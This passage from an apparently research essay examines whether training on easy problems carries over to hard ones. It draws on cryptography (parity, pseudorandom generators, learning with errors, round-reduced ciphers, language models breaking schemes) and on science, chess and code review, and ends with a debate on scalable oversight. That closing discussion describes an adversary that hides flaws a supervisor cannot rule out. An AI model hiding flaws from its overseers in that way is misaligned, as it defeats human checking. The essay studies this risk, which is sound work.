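|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.91 |
| 50 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.0009 |
| 64 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.00000005 |

The model follows the same procedure at 64 bits as at 10, but at 64 bits it has too few guesses. On a graph, this would look like a skill that carries over up to 40 bits and then fails. The point of failure depends on the number of guesses. With 1,024 times as many, the model would find 50-bit secrets with probability 0.91. With only 1,000, it would find 98% of 10-bit secrets and about 0.1% of 20-bit ones, even though it knew just as much.

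Training a model on 64-bit puzzles would not help it solve harder ones, because it already knows the procedure and the answers to old puzzles contain no information about the secret in a new one.

Trial division has the same limit. A model that can do $10^{12}$ divisions and tries each whole number in turn can factor every semiprime up to $10^{24}$, because the smaller prime is at most $10^{12}$. On a 260-digit semiprime with two primes of equal length, it might need around $10^{130}$ divisions.

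However, a failure at factoring is harder to interpret because factoring has shortcuts. A model that has learned only trial division lacks the time to factor a 60-digit semiprime that way, but better methods would factor it quickly. The model could therefore succeed with more computation or by learning those methods. As far as anyone knows, only more computation would help it break a good block cipher.

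### A rule that one kind of learner misses

Parity puzzles are hard for some learners and very easy for others. The experimenter secretly picks some positions in an $n$-bit string. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise.

Three examples can settle a 3-bit puzzle. Suppose 010 has label 0, while 110 and 011 have label 1. The first example shows that position 2 is not in the secret set, because its only 1 is there and its label is 0. The second then shows that position 1 is in the set, and the third shows that position 3 is. This method is Gaussian elimination, which also quickly solves planted linear equations when they contain no errors. It scales well, since a 100-bit puzzle takes little more than 100 random examples and about a million elementary steps.

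A statistical-query learner would make no progress. Kearns introduced this kind of learner while studying how to learn from data with some wrong labels. It queries averages, such as how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1, and has no access to individual examples. The averages it receives are accurate only to within a tolerance $\tau$. Many standard learning algorithms can work this way.

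You can learn almost nothing about a parity rule from averages, because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings. In the 3-bit puzzle, the label is 1 half the time whether the first bit is 1 or 0. The same is true of the other relevant bit, so neither bit predicts the label on its own.

The lower bound makes this precise. Take any query whose value on each example lies between −1 and 1. For every possible secret set $S$, let $c_S$ be the difference between the true average under that parity rule and the average if the labels were coin flips. Because the parity rules are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of these differences cannot add up to more than 1:

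$$\sum_S c_S^2 \le 1$$

So at most $1/\tau^2$ of the rules can shift the average by more than $\tau$. Under all the others, the learner may receive the reply it would get for coin flips, which is within the tolerance. Such a reply rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates, and $T$ queries rule out at most $T/\tau^2$. If the secret set contains $k$ of the $n$ positions, with $k$ fixed, the number of candidates grows like $n^k$. The learner therefore needs

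$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \ge \Omega(n^k)$$

where $\Omega(n^k)$ means at least some constant multiple of $n^k$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) states the bound in this form. For a 100-bit puzzle in which any set of positions is possible, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ candidates. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query eliminates at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs around $10^{26}$ queries. Unlike the results about pseudorandom functions, this one does not rest on any unproven assumption.

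Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it uses the exact label of each example. For the same reason, it fails if the experimenter flips a random tenth of the labels, since the errors compound as the solver combines equations. The resulting problem, noisy parity, is learning with errors on single bits. Servedio reports that the fastest known algorithm for it takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and that most researchers expect no polynomial-time algorithm. A little noise therefore turns a puzzle that only some learners fail to solve into one that apparently no efficient learner can solve.

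### What the parity bound implies for neural networks

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. This gradient is an average over examples, so it closely resembles the answers to a set of statistical queries. Researchers therefore often use statistical-query bounds as a guide to what networks cannot learn.

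Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between query bounds and training "tenuous". A query bound allows the errors in the replies to queries to be as unhelpful as possible. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, the errors come from the particular examples in the batch, which carry information about the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a limit on queries implies a limit on a training run only with a further proof that queries could have reproduced the run. The argument works best for an idealised method that averages over all possible examples and then adds independent noise.

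Whether real training can beat statistical queries depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradient. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed that training on one example at a time can learn parities better than any statistical-query algorithm. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to batches of $b$ examples with gradients rounded to multiples of $\rho$. If $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$, gradient descent can imitate any method that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. If $b$ is far above $\log(n)/\rho^2$, it can do no more than statistical queries can. With gradients rounded to multiples of 1/1,024, the first case covers batches of under 128 examples, and the second covers batches of many millions.

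This power requires a specially designed network. Barzilai and Shamir call the one that learns parities highly synthetic, and cite strong experimental evidence that standard networks find parities hard to learn. They also prove a limit for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without relying on statistical queries. Their target functions are periodic functions, which are continuous relatives of parity. A standard two-layer network cannot learn them if the number of examples is polynomial in the number of inputs. The useful signal in each gradient is so weak compared with the randomness of the examples that the weights drift almost at random and do not line up with the directions the target depends on.

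There are good reasons to expect an ordinary network to fail at parity, but they concern the network and its training. A solver can still learn that each label is a linear equation. Someone who knows this can quickly solve later puzzles of any reasonable length, and so can a model that writes and runs a short elimination program. Noise-free parity is therefore a bad choice for an experimenter who wants a structureless puzzle, even if a network trained on it scores no better than chance.

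### Hard in one direction only

Access to a computer also matters for puzzles that are truly hard, because they are hard in only one direction. For example, a model that can run code needs only one line to compute a sentence's hash with SHA-256, a widely used public hash function, but finding a sentence that has a given hash is hard.

An experimenter could easily choose a task that looks structureless but that a model can solve with tools. Suppose the task is to say whether the hash of a given text begins with a 1. The labels look random to a model that only studies examples. But the function is public and uses no secret key, so the argument about distinguishers does not apply, and a model with a code tool can compute the hash and score 100%. Adding a secret key does not fix this if the model can submit the test item to a program that holds the key.

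### Which of these failures concern generalization

A model generalizes if the rule it learned in training also gives the right answers on new cases. No efficient learner can do this when the labels depend on a secret key, assuming the function is pseudorandom. A model that runs out of guesses on a 64-bit secret has not failed to generalize, since its rule is right and it lacks only computation. A network that fails at noise-free parity does fail to generalize, but because of its training method, since another learner would succeed on the same data.

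Oversight researchers fear that a model could learn a skill from labelled hard problems, which nobody can supply, but will not learn it from easy ones. None of these cases quite matches that failure. In the secret-key and exhaustive-search cases, labelled hard problems would not teach the skill either. In the parity case, they would teach a statistical-query learner almost nothing, but about a hundred of them would be enough for Gaussian elimination.

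## What neural networks learn as structure is hidden by degrees

Ordinary neural networks can learn parity when the secret set is small. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* tested this on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions, so there were at most 27,405 possible sets. It trained 15 kinds of network by gradient descent, from standard two-layer networks to single neurons with unusual response curves. For every kind of network and every puzzle size, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in a fifth or more of the runs. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

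For most of a typical run, accuracy stayed close to 50%, then jumped to 100%. Before the jump, the network was gradually giving more weight to the secret positions, but its accuracy did not show it. If it had been guessing at random until it got lucky, some of a million runs would have succeeded unusually early, and none did. An experimenter who stops a run before the jump could therefore mistake a learnable puzzle for one with no usable structure.

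Training time at first grew roughly as a fixed power of the string's length, but the power increased for longer strings. A curve fitted to the small puzzles would therefore have underestimated the training time for larger ones.

### Parity with intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training examples show the intermediate steps. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, and the string is 10110. The running parity is 1 after the first secret position, 0 after the second and 1 after the third. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out these running parities before the answer. Each running parity depends only on the previous one and a single bit of the string, so averages over the examples now reveal which bit matters. For 20 secret positions in a 100-bit string, the network can make 20 searches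 among 100 positions instead of one search among about $5 \times 10^{20}$ sets.

Without the intermediate steps, training on 100-bit strings used up the budget of examples once there were four secret positions. When the steps were included, a one-layer transformer learned every size tested, from 20 secret positions to all 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of positions. Earlier proofs agree with these results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved that a simple network needs polynomially many training updates with labelled steps and exponentially many without them. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it receives the correct steps.

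Other details of the training also mattered. On 20-bit strings with six secret positions and no working, most of the networks Wen and colleagues tried reached perfect accuracy after 1,000 passes through the same 10,000 examples. One network that succeeded with 50,000 examples failed with a million.

Writing out the working requires knowing the secret, however, and in oversight nobody can supply worked solutions to the hard tasks. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on only the final answers, using 20-bit strings with 10 secret positions. Only the first bit varied in the first phase, and each later phase let one more bit vary. Each phase also added an internal step, in which the network computed a list of numbers and read it back in, without being told what the numbers should mean. Its accuracy stayed almost perfect through all 20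 phases. A network trained on the same curriculum without the extra steps did steadily worse as more bits varied, and one with neither never beat chance.

The curriculum reveals the secret set one position at a time, which makes this a less promising case of easy problems helping with hard ones than it looks. If flipping the newly freed bit changes the label, that position is in the set. A person who could request such examples would solve the whole puzzle with 21 of them. The easy phases also can't replace the hard ones. After phase 19 the network has seen no evidence about whether position 20 is in the set, so without labelled examples from the last phase it could only guess.

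*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) avoids that second problem with a different curriculum, which starts with sparse strings, in which most bits have the same value. Every position varies in some of these easy examples, so together they determine the entire rule. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network trained on the sparse strings first can learn large parities, while fully connected networks trained on the same mixture without that ordering need more training steps.

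### Random numbers that are not very random

Parity is a simple rule once you know the positions. The random-number generators in ordinary software are more complicated, and their output looks like noise, but their designers never meant them to resist an attacker.

The simplest kind, a linear congruential generator, multiplies the last number by $a$, adds $c$ and takes the remainder after division by $m$, which is called the modulus:

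$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

With $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and $m = 16$, starting from 1, the generator produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on. The numbers alternate between odd and even, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps, and the digit before it repeats every four. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) found that transformers could predict such sequences from their earlier terms, with values of $a$ and $c$ that had not appeared in training. This worked for moduli up to $2^{32}$ when the modulus was the same as in training, and up to $2^{16}$ when the modulus was also new.

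Permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the numerical library NumPy, hide these cycles. They keep the number $x_t$ secret, mix its high digits into its low ones, rotate the result by an amount that depends on the top digits, and publish only part of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer transformers on about a million sequences from generators with a 16-bit secret state and 8-bit outputs. Each sequence had its own combination of $a$ and $c$, and the test sequences used new values. After seeing 128 numbers of a test sequence, a model trained on one type of generator predicted the next number almost perfectly. A model trained on several types at once was right more than 90% of the time after 512 numbers. On a simpler generator that published only the top bit of its state, accuracy reached 95% by the 256th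 bit.

In these experiments, results on small generators predicted results on larger ones unusually well. For moduli $m$ from $2^{14}$ to $2^{22}$, the models needed about $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ numbers to exceed 90% accuracy, or 128 numbers at $2^{16}$ and 1,024 at $2^{22}$, with no sudden collapse as the modulus grew. But the same formula gives about $9 \times 10^{18}$ numbers for NumPy's 128-bit default generator, which is more than any model could process.

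That figure describes what these transformers do with the sequence, not how hard the generator is to predict. Tao and Barkeshli cite an earlier attack, designed by people, that recovers the 128-bit state from 64 outputs, although it requires the multiplier and can take 20,000 hours of processor time. The transformers didn't find this better shortcut. Their accuracy tends to jump at positions that are powers of two, which suggests that they still rely on repeating digits.

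### Training on a small modulus before a large one

Tao and Barkeshli's most relevant finding for oversight is that models learned generators with moduli of $2^{20}$ and above only with help from smaller generators. In their abstract, they describe this as a "critical necessity for curriculum learning". After 75,000 training steps on $2^{20}$ alone, a model predicted the 640th number correctly 4% of the time. A model that started from the weights of one trained on $2^{18}$ skipped the long period without progress and became far more accurate. Adding a few sequences from the smaller generator, starting at 1% of the data and falling to zero, helped a little more.

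"Necessity" is too strong, since the experiments had a fixed training budget and a longer run on large moduli alone might have succeeded. But the benefit is large and has a plausible explanation. The models had learned to group numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, regardless of rotation. For example, they grouped 00101111 with 01011110, because each is a rotation of the other. The same grouping is useful at every modulus, so a model that starts with it can go straight on to the rest of the problem. This fits the idea of a learnable insight quite well, since a concept learned on easy instances reduces the training needed for harder ones.

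However, mixing sequences with modulus $2^{16}$ into the training data improved accuracy at $2^{18}$ even when the model had not learned to predict the $2^{16}$ sequences. An experimenter who measured only accuracy on the easier $2^{16}$ task would have missed this benefit.

The finding also falls short of easy-to-hard generalization, because the models still trained on large-modulus sequences and were given the correct next number every time. Tao and Barkeshli could not have skipped that stage, because their models treat each output as a separate symbol, and a model trained on 9-bit outputs has no symbols for half of the 10-bit ones. A model that read and wrote individual bits could be tested on a larger generator without further training, but Tao and Barkeshli avoided this format because it makes the sequences several times longer. The experiment shows that easy training can make later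 hard training much more effective. Whether it can replace hard training on these generators remains untested.

### Learning with errors

Learning with errors, where slightly wrong equations hide a secret list of numbers, is a much harder target. Transformers have made progress mainly on secrets that are all zeros except for a few ones.

The first such attack, *SALSA* (2022), trains a transformer on equations that share one secret and then extracts the secret from the trained model. It recovered secrets up to 128 entries long, but these contained only three or four ones, according to *SALSA VERDE* (2023), a later paper in the series. There are about 10.7 million ways to place four ones among 128 positions, few enough for a computer to try them all. According to *SALSA*, larger models should be able to handle longer secrets, but are less likely to handle secrets with more ones, because transformers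 are poor at the wrap-round arithmetic that the equations use.

The next attack, called PICANTE, recovered secrets of up to 350 entries with up to 60 ones, which leaves around $10^{68}$ possibilities, far too many to try. The improvement came from changes to the method. PICANTE first combines the equations using lattice reduction, an established technique that makes their coefficients smaller. It then reads the secret from the positions in the equations that the transformer weights most heavily. Part of the attack's success is therefore due to a classical algorithm that makes the puzzle easier before the network receives it.

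*SALSA VERDE* extended the attack to other kinds of secret. For comparison, it cites a standard for computing on encrypted data that recommends secret lists of 1,024 entries, each −1, 0 or 1. *NoMod* (2025) reviews this series of attacks and says the original needs millions of equations and becomes less effective as the list gets longer or contains more ones.

An experimenter could vary the amount of structure by changing the number of ones in the secret, since a network can find a pattern when there are few ones, but there may be none when there are many. This is less suitable for studying easy-to-hard training, because each model in these attacks learns to reproduce one secret's equations rather than a general method for finding secrets that it could apply to the next puzzle.

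### Ciphers with some of their rounds removed

A block cipher repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, many times. Cryptographers routinely test weakened versions with fewer rounds. The full version of Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks and a 64-bit key, has 22 rounds.

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained neural networks on shortened versions of the cipher Speck. He encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a particular way, and trained the networks to distinguish the resulting pairs of outputs from those of random messages. After enough rounds, no trace of the original difference should remain, and a network should do no better than chance. According to *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022), Gohr's networks beat chance on versions with five to eight rounds. He recovered keys from versions with 11 and 12 rounds by adding conventional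 techniques at either end.

By 2022, later researchers had networks that worked on nine rounds of Speck. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) reports networks that work on up to 12 rounds of a related cipher, Simeck, and practical key recovery on up to 17. At nine and ten rounds, these networks outperformed a method that used the complete distribution of differences between outputs, so they must have found some further pattern. Researchers have also applied deep learning to other types of attack, such as those in *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025). These advances add a few rounds but do not break the full ciphers.

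An attacker's success at one number of rounds can be a very poor guide to success at the next. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AES, the standard block cipher, which has ten rounds in its 128-bit version. The best known attack takes about $2^{16}$ steps on five rounds, $2^{40}$ on six and $2^{100}$ on seven. A laptop can run the first in an instant and a patient researcher can run the second, but nobody can run the third. Someone who plotted an attacker's success on four, five and six rounds could see success on all three and have no warning of failure at seven. For Speck, the best published attack covers 14 of the 22 rounds and is only about ten times faster than trying every key.

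### Language models as codebreakers

General-purpose language models can now attempt such attacks without special training. Fluri and colleagues gave five of them the source code of real cryptographic schemes and let them submit programs, which had to break the scheme again with fresh secrets. The benchmark includes 142 schemes with almost no known practical attacks. Each has a full-strength version and three weakened ones, intended to take about $2^{30}$ to $2^{40}$, $2^{40}$ to $2^{60}$ and $2^{60}$ to $2^{80}$ operations to break. The figures below show the share each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

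| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

Little of the models' codebreaking skill carries over to full-strength schemes, even though their overall scores decline gently. Fluri and colleagues checked how each attack worked. Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easy versions by cryptanalysis, meaning that it attacked the mathematics of the weakened scheme, but only about eight of the hard ones. The other models each broke between 13 and 21 easy versions this way, but only about one hard version. At full strength the five models together broke 14 schemes, of which ten had programming errors in the supplied code, two had gaps in their specifications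 and only two had flaws in the design itself. Bugs don't get harder to find when the key gets longer, so they raised the scores on the right-hand side of the table.

The difficulty labels are also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed most of the weakened settings, and some of those settings introduced new mistakes that the models exploited. No program could perform $2^{60}$ operations within the time limit, so for every success on a version labeled "hard", either the model used a faster attack than the label assumed or the label was wrong.

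When the models failed, they had usually identified the scheme and its likely weakness correctly, but they often then used a general-purpose solver that ran out of time. On an 18-round version of the cipher Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out which specialised attack was appropriate but went back to the general solver. Like the model that tries every key, a general solver can finish on a weakened scheme but has no realistic chance of finishing on the full one.

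Models attacking one scheme, AIMer, did not always do better in easier settings. The attacker may run AIMer's core function on the same hidden secret with different public inputs, and each input gives more equations about the secret. Fluri and colleagues tested the models with unlimited inputs and with limits of 150, 25, 15 and 11. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded only with unlimited inputs, while Mythos 5 failed with unlimited inputs but succeeded with 150 and with 25. The tighter limits seem to have led it to a cleverer method, which needs at least about 24 inputs. No model succeeded with 15 or 11. The threshold depends on the method, so a new method could change it.

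These results date from July 2026 and may understate what the best systems could do at the time, because the safeguards of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests. They also involve no training on easy schemes, so they measure how skill varies with difficulty but not how training on easy schemes transfers to harder ones. There is even less evidence on networks trained directly on secure generators. Tao and Barkeshli leave that question to future work, but if the generators are as good as cryptographers believe, such a network should do no better than guessing.

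### Finding a positive control

A positive control for easy-to-hard generalization has to be a task on which training with easy examples alone is known to improve performance on hard ones. None of these experiments quite establishes that, because the curricula for parity and random numbers go on to include labelled hard examples, and the language models had no task-specific training. Any family chosen as the control would therefore need to be tested in a pilot study.

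Parity with sparse strings is probably the safest candidate. The easy examples contain everything needed to identify the rule, which the experimenter can confirm with Gaussian elimination before training any network. A network that can write out intermediate steps could plausibly apply the rule to dense strings. However, the task is less realistic because the hard strings contain nothing new to discover.

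Permuted congruential generators are a better proxy for tasks with learnable structure. Their output looks random, and the useful concepts take a long time to learn but remain useful at larger sizes. To test training on easy examples alone, the experimenter would have to present the numbers as bits and give the model enough of each sequence. Otherwise, a model trained on short sequences might fail on a larger generator only because it had never handled a long sequence.

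Shortened ciphers have a practical advantage over both. Speck's output is 32 bits long whether it runs for five rounds or 22, so an experimenter can train a network on five rounds and test it unchanged on six, seven or eight. Gohr's results show that there is still a pattern to find at those round counts, but not that a network trained on five rounds would recognise it at six. A pilot study should check this first.

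## Where the difficulty of science, strategy and code review comes from

Cryptographers design ciphers to leave an attacker nothing to learn. Nobody designed chemistry, chess or ordinary software with that aim, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be hard in the same way.

The table compares finding the 128-bit key of a good block cipher with one task each from science, strategy and code review. The science task is to answer a question from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. The strategy task is to choose a move in chess or Go, and the code-review task is to find a bug in a proposed change to a program.

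| | Cipher key | GPQA question | Move in chess or Go | Bug in a code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a proposed answer cheap to check? | Yes | Sometimes, for a specialist | Rarely | Often for a reported bug, but not for a claim that there are none |
| Does a partly right answer help? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do hard cases share parts with easy ones? | Only the procedure | Largely | Largely | Partly |
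| Does expertise lower the cost? | Hardly | A great deal | A great deal | Yes, especially knowledge of the project |
| Do cases of equal size differ in difficulty? | Hardly | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |

A partly correct answer is often useful in science and strategy, but not in guessing the key to a good cipher. If a proposed key is right in 127 of its 128 bits, the decrypted message is still gibberish, as it would be if every bit were wrong. The solver can't tell that she is close, so she can't improve her guess one bit at a time. A hard-core bit gives a similar guarantee for a single fact about an answer. By contrast, a chemist who rules out two of four options raises her chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%, and a chess player who sees only that a move wins a pawn has usually found a decent move.

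Failed code reviews, unlike wrong keys, can also be ranked by how far they got. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sorted AI reviewers' failures by whether the reviewer opened the file with the bug, whether its review discussed that file, and whether its diagnosis was correct.

### What expertise is worth

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that specialists who held or were working towards PhDs answered 65% of GPQA questions in their own fields correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Random guessing would give 25%, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know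 the answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

A cryptographer gains no comparable advantage in searching for the key of a good cipher. She and a novice who ran the same software on the same computer would be equally unlikely to find it. (Factoring is different, because an expert knows the number field sieve and a novice may know only trial division.)

The full set of GPQA questions is a better guide to the gap between specialists and outsiders than GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 that AI researchers usually quote. The Diamond questions were chosen because both specialists had answered them correctly and most outsiders had not, so part of the gap there comes from the selection.

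AI models have since closed the gap. The best model scored 39% when GPQA came out in late 2023, and frontier models passed the specialists' range within about a year. By 1 September 2026 the top score on the Diamond questions was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and the company had stopped running the test on new models because the results no longer distinguished them. Extra guesses alone can't explain this improvement, because a model taking an exam gets no signal that an option is wrong before it has to choose, as it would when trying a wrong key. The models must have acquired knowledge or methods, though some may also have been trained on the questions, since the benchmark is public.

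GPQA covers only part of what makes science hard, because its questions already had known answers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Forecasting results is closer than answering such questions to what a researcher has to do when deciding which experiment to run.

Chess and Go are perhaps the clearest case of learnable insight. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Its neural network had learned which moves were worth examining and which side had the better position, so it needed to search far fewer positions.

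Like chess, a block cipher has short, public rules, and anyone can generate as many practice puzzles as they like. Practice at chess builds judgement that makes the next position easier to assess, but as far as anyone knows, finding one key doesn't reduce the work of finding the next. Much of chess judgement carries over between positions. For example, a complicated middlegame may depend on whether an exchange of pieces would lead to a winning endgame, and a beginner can study endgames separately.

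Chess positions with the same few pieces can differ enormously in difficulty. One may allow checkmate on the next move, while another needs dozens of precise moves. By contrast, one random 128-bit key is about as hard to find as another, and for problems with a random self-reduction, mathematicians can prove that difficulty is similarly uniform across instances.

### What makes a bug hard to find

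Developers miss many bugs when they review code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, with deliberately inserted faults. Those who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the faults. Reviewers of ordinary commercial software may do worse on serious faults. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic.

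Models have improved quickly at code review. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems, which used the 2025 models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, detected about a third. Yang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 open-source changes that contained bugs. In half of the changes, human reviewers had caught the bugs before the change was merged into the main program, and in the other half the bugs came to light only later. With its five top-ranked comments, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 5, released five months later, caught 71.9%.

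The two benchmarks agree better than these figures suggest. The original reviewers had missed all the defects that Pereira and colleagues used. On the bugs in the larger set that reviewers had also missed, GPT-5-mini scored 33.4%, compared with 33.7% on the smaller benchmark. The close match is partly luck, since the two teams gave the model different tools. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the missed bugs in the larger set. Neither benchmark measures how well people would do on the same changes. Yang and colleagues report 50% for human reviewers, but only because they took half their bugs from those that reviewers had caught.

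Yang and colleagues also estimated which features made a bug hard to find, holding the others constant. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when a reviewer had to look elsewhere, run the program or know the project. Large changes were harder to review than small ones, but the size of the whole repository made no significant difference. Detection fell by as much as 25.5% on two private company repositories, whereas a 128-bit key is equally hard to find at any company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for just a fifth of the drop in detection.

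Hard bugs share parts with easy ones, but they may depend on a fact that no easy example contains. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too soon, in five short functions, and Claude found all five in every run. When the bug instead broke a convention that was not stated in the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. These samples are tiny, but *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a larger test, found that eight AI reviewers caught on average 73.1% of security flaws that involved misuse of memory and only 51.5% of those that involved faulty logic. About a third of the logic flaws came from one project, V8, where detection was poor, but even outside V8 every reviewer caught a smaller share of logic flaws than of memory flaws.

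Extra computation helps, but much less than it would in a blind search. Yang and colleagues raised the detection rate of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 36% to 57% by letting it reason for longer, at 23 times the cost. If every bug had been an equally hard search problem with a 36% chance of success per attempt, 23 independent attempts would have found practically all of them. So either the bugs vary widely in difficulty or the model lacks something that more computation doesn't supply, and the results on hidden bugs suggest both. Prompting the reviewer to explore more improved results by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more.

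People and models also tend to find different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that ChatGPT found only 10% of the quality issues that human reviewers had raised in 240 proposed changes, although about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful issues. Two solvers looking for a cipher key can divide the possible keys between them, but neither will see anything the other has overlooked.

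### Whether anyone can check the answer

Checking is the most important of the five properties for oversight. A supervisor can test a proposed key in a fraction of a second by encrypting a known message with it and comparing the results. Factors are just as easy to check. If every task were like this, nobody would need scalable oversight, because it wouldn't matter whether an AI system was trustworthy or how it reached its answer.

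Many AI safety proposals assume that checking is easier than doing, even for tasks that are harder to check than cryptographic puzzles. Leike calls this assumption a common theme of scalable oversight and relies on it in his plan for people to evaluate alignment research done by AI systems. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

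The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition comes from studying NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to verify. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

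Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. A customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

Wentworth answered that this advice could fail against an adversary, who will look for flawed work that the customer believes to be clear. The customer has to rule out every possible flaw, whereas the adversary needs only one that goes unnoticed. If missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review one. (Christiano retorted that nobody would then be competent to write one either.)

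In chess, the number of possibilities needed to check a claim grows quickly. Suppose a player claims to have a forced checkmate in three moves, and her opponent always has about 30 legal replies. To verify the claim, a checker must confirm that she has an answer to each reply, which means following 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. For a checkmate in ten moves, the same calculation gives about 20 trillion lines. Most claims about good moves are vaguer than this, and nobody could check them completely.

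Christiano mainly argued that a supervisor doesn't have to look for flaws alone, because AI systems can point them out. He agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but thought that a correct claim of a problem is quite easy to verify in practice. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples to this even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, in fields such as software security where an attacker can prove a flaw is real by breaking in.

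Some evidence supports Christiano. In an industrial study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), reviewers took about 10 minutes to check an automated bug warning, but only about 3 when a language model explained it. A more direct test at OpenAI was inconclusive. Leike and his colleagues trained a model to criticise code, then asked people to tell correct programs from flawed ones without running them. The model had become better at finding bugs, and people who saw its criticisms were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference could have been chance.

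Even experts do not always check the claims they accept. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One thought a criticism of a paper's code seemed correct but admitted not having read all of it, and another used an AI coding tool to check. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, said in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than 100 issues found with AI tools. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), he also cautioned that such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

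A supervisor can therefore often confirm a reported bug. But before she runs the code, she wants to know whether any serious bugs remain, and she can't learn that from any single report. One commenter on Wentworth's post made this objection to Christiano, adding that repeated rounds of reports and repairs aren't by themselves a reason to trust the final version.

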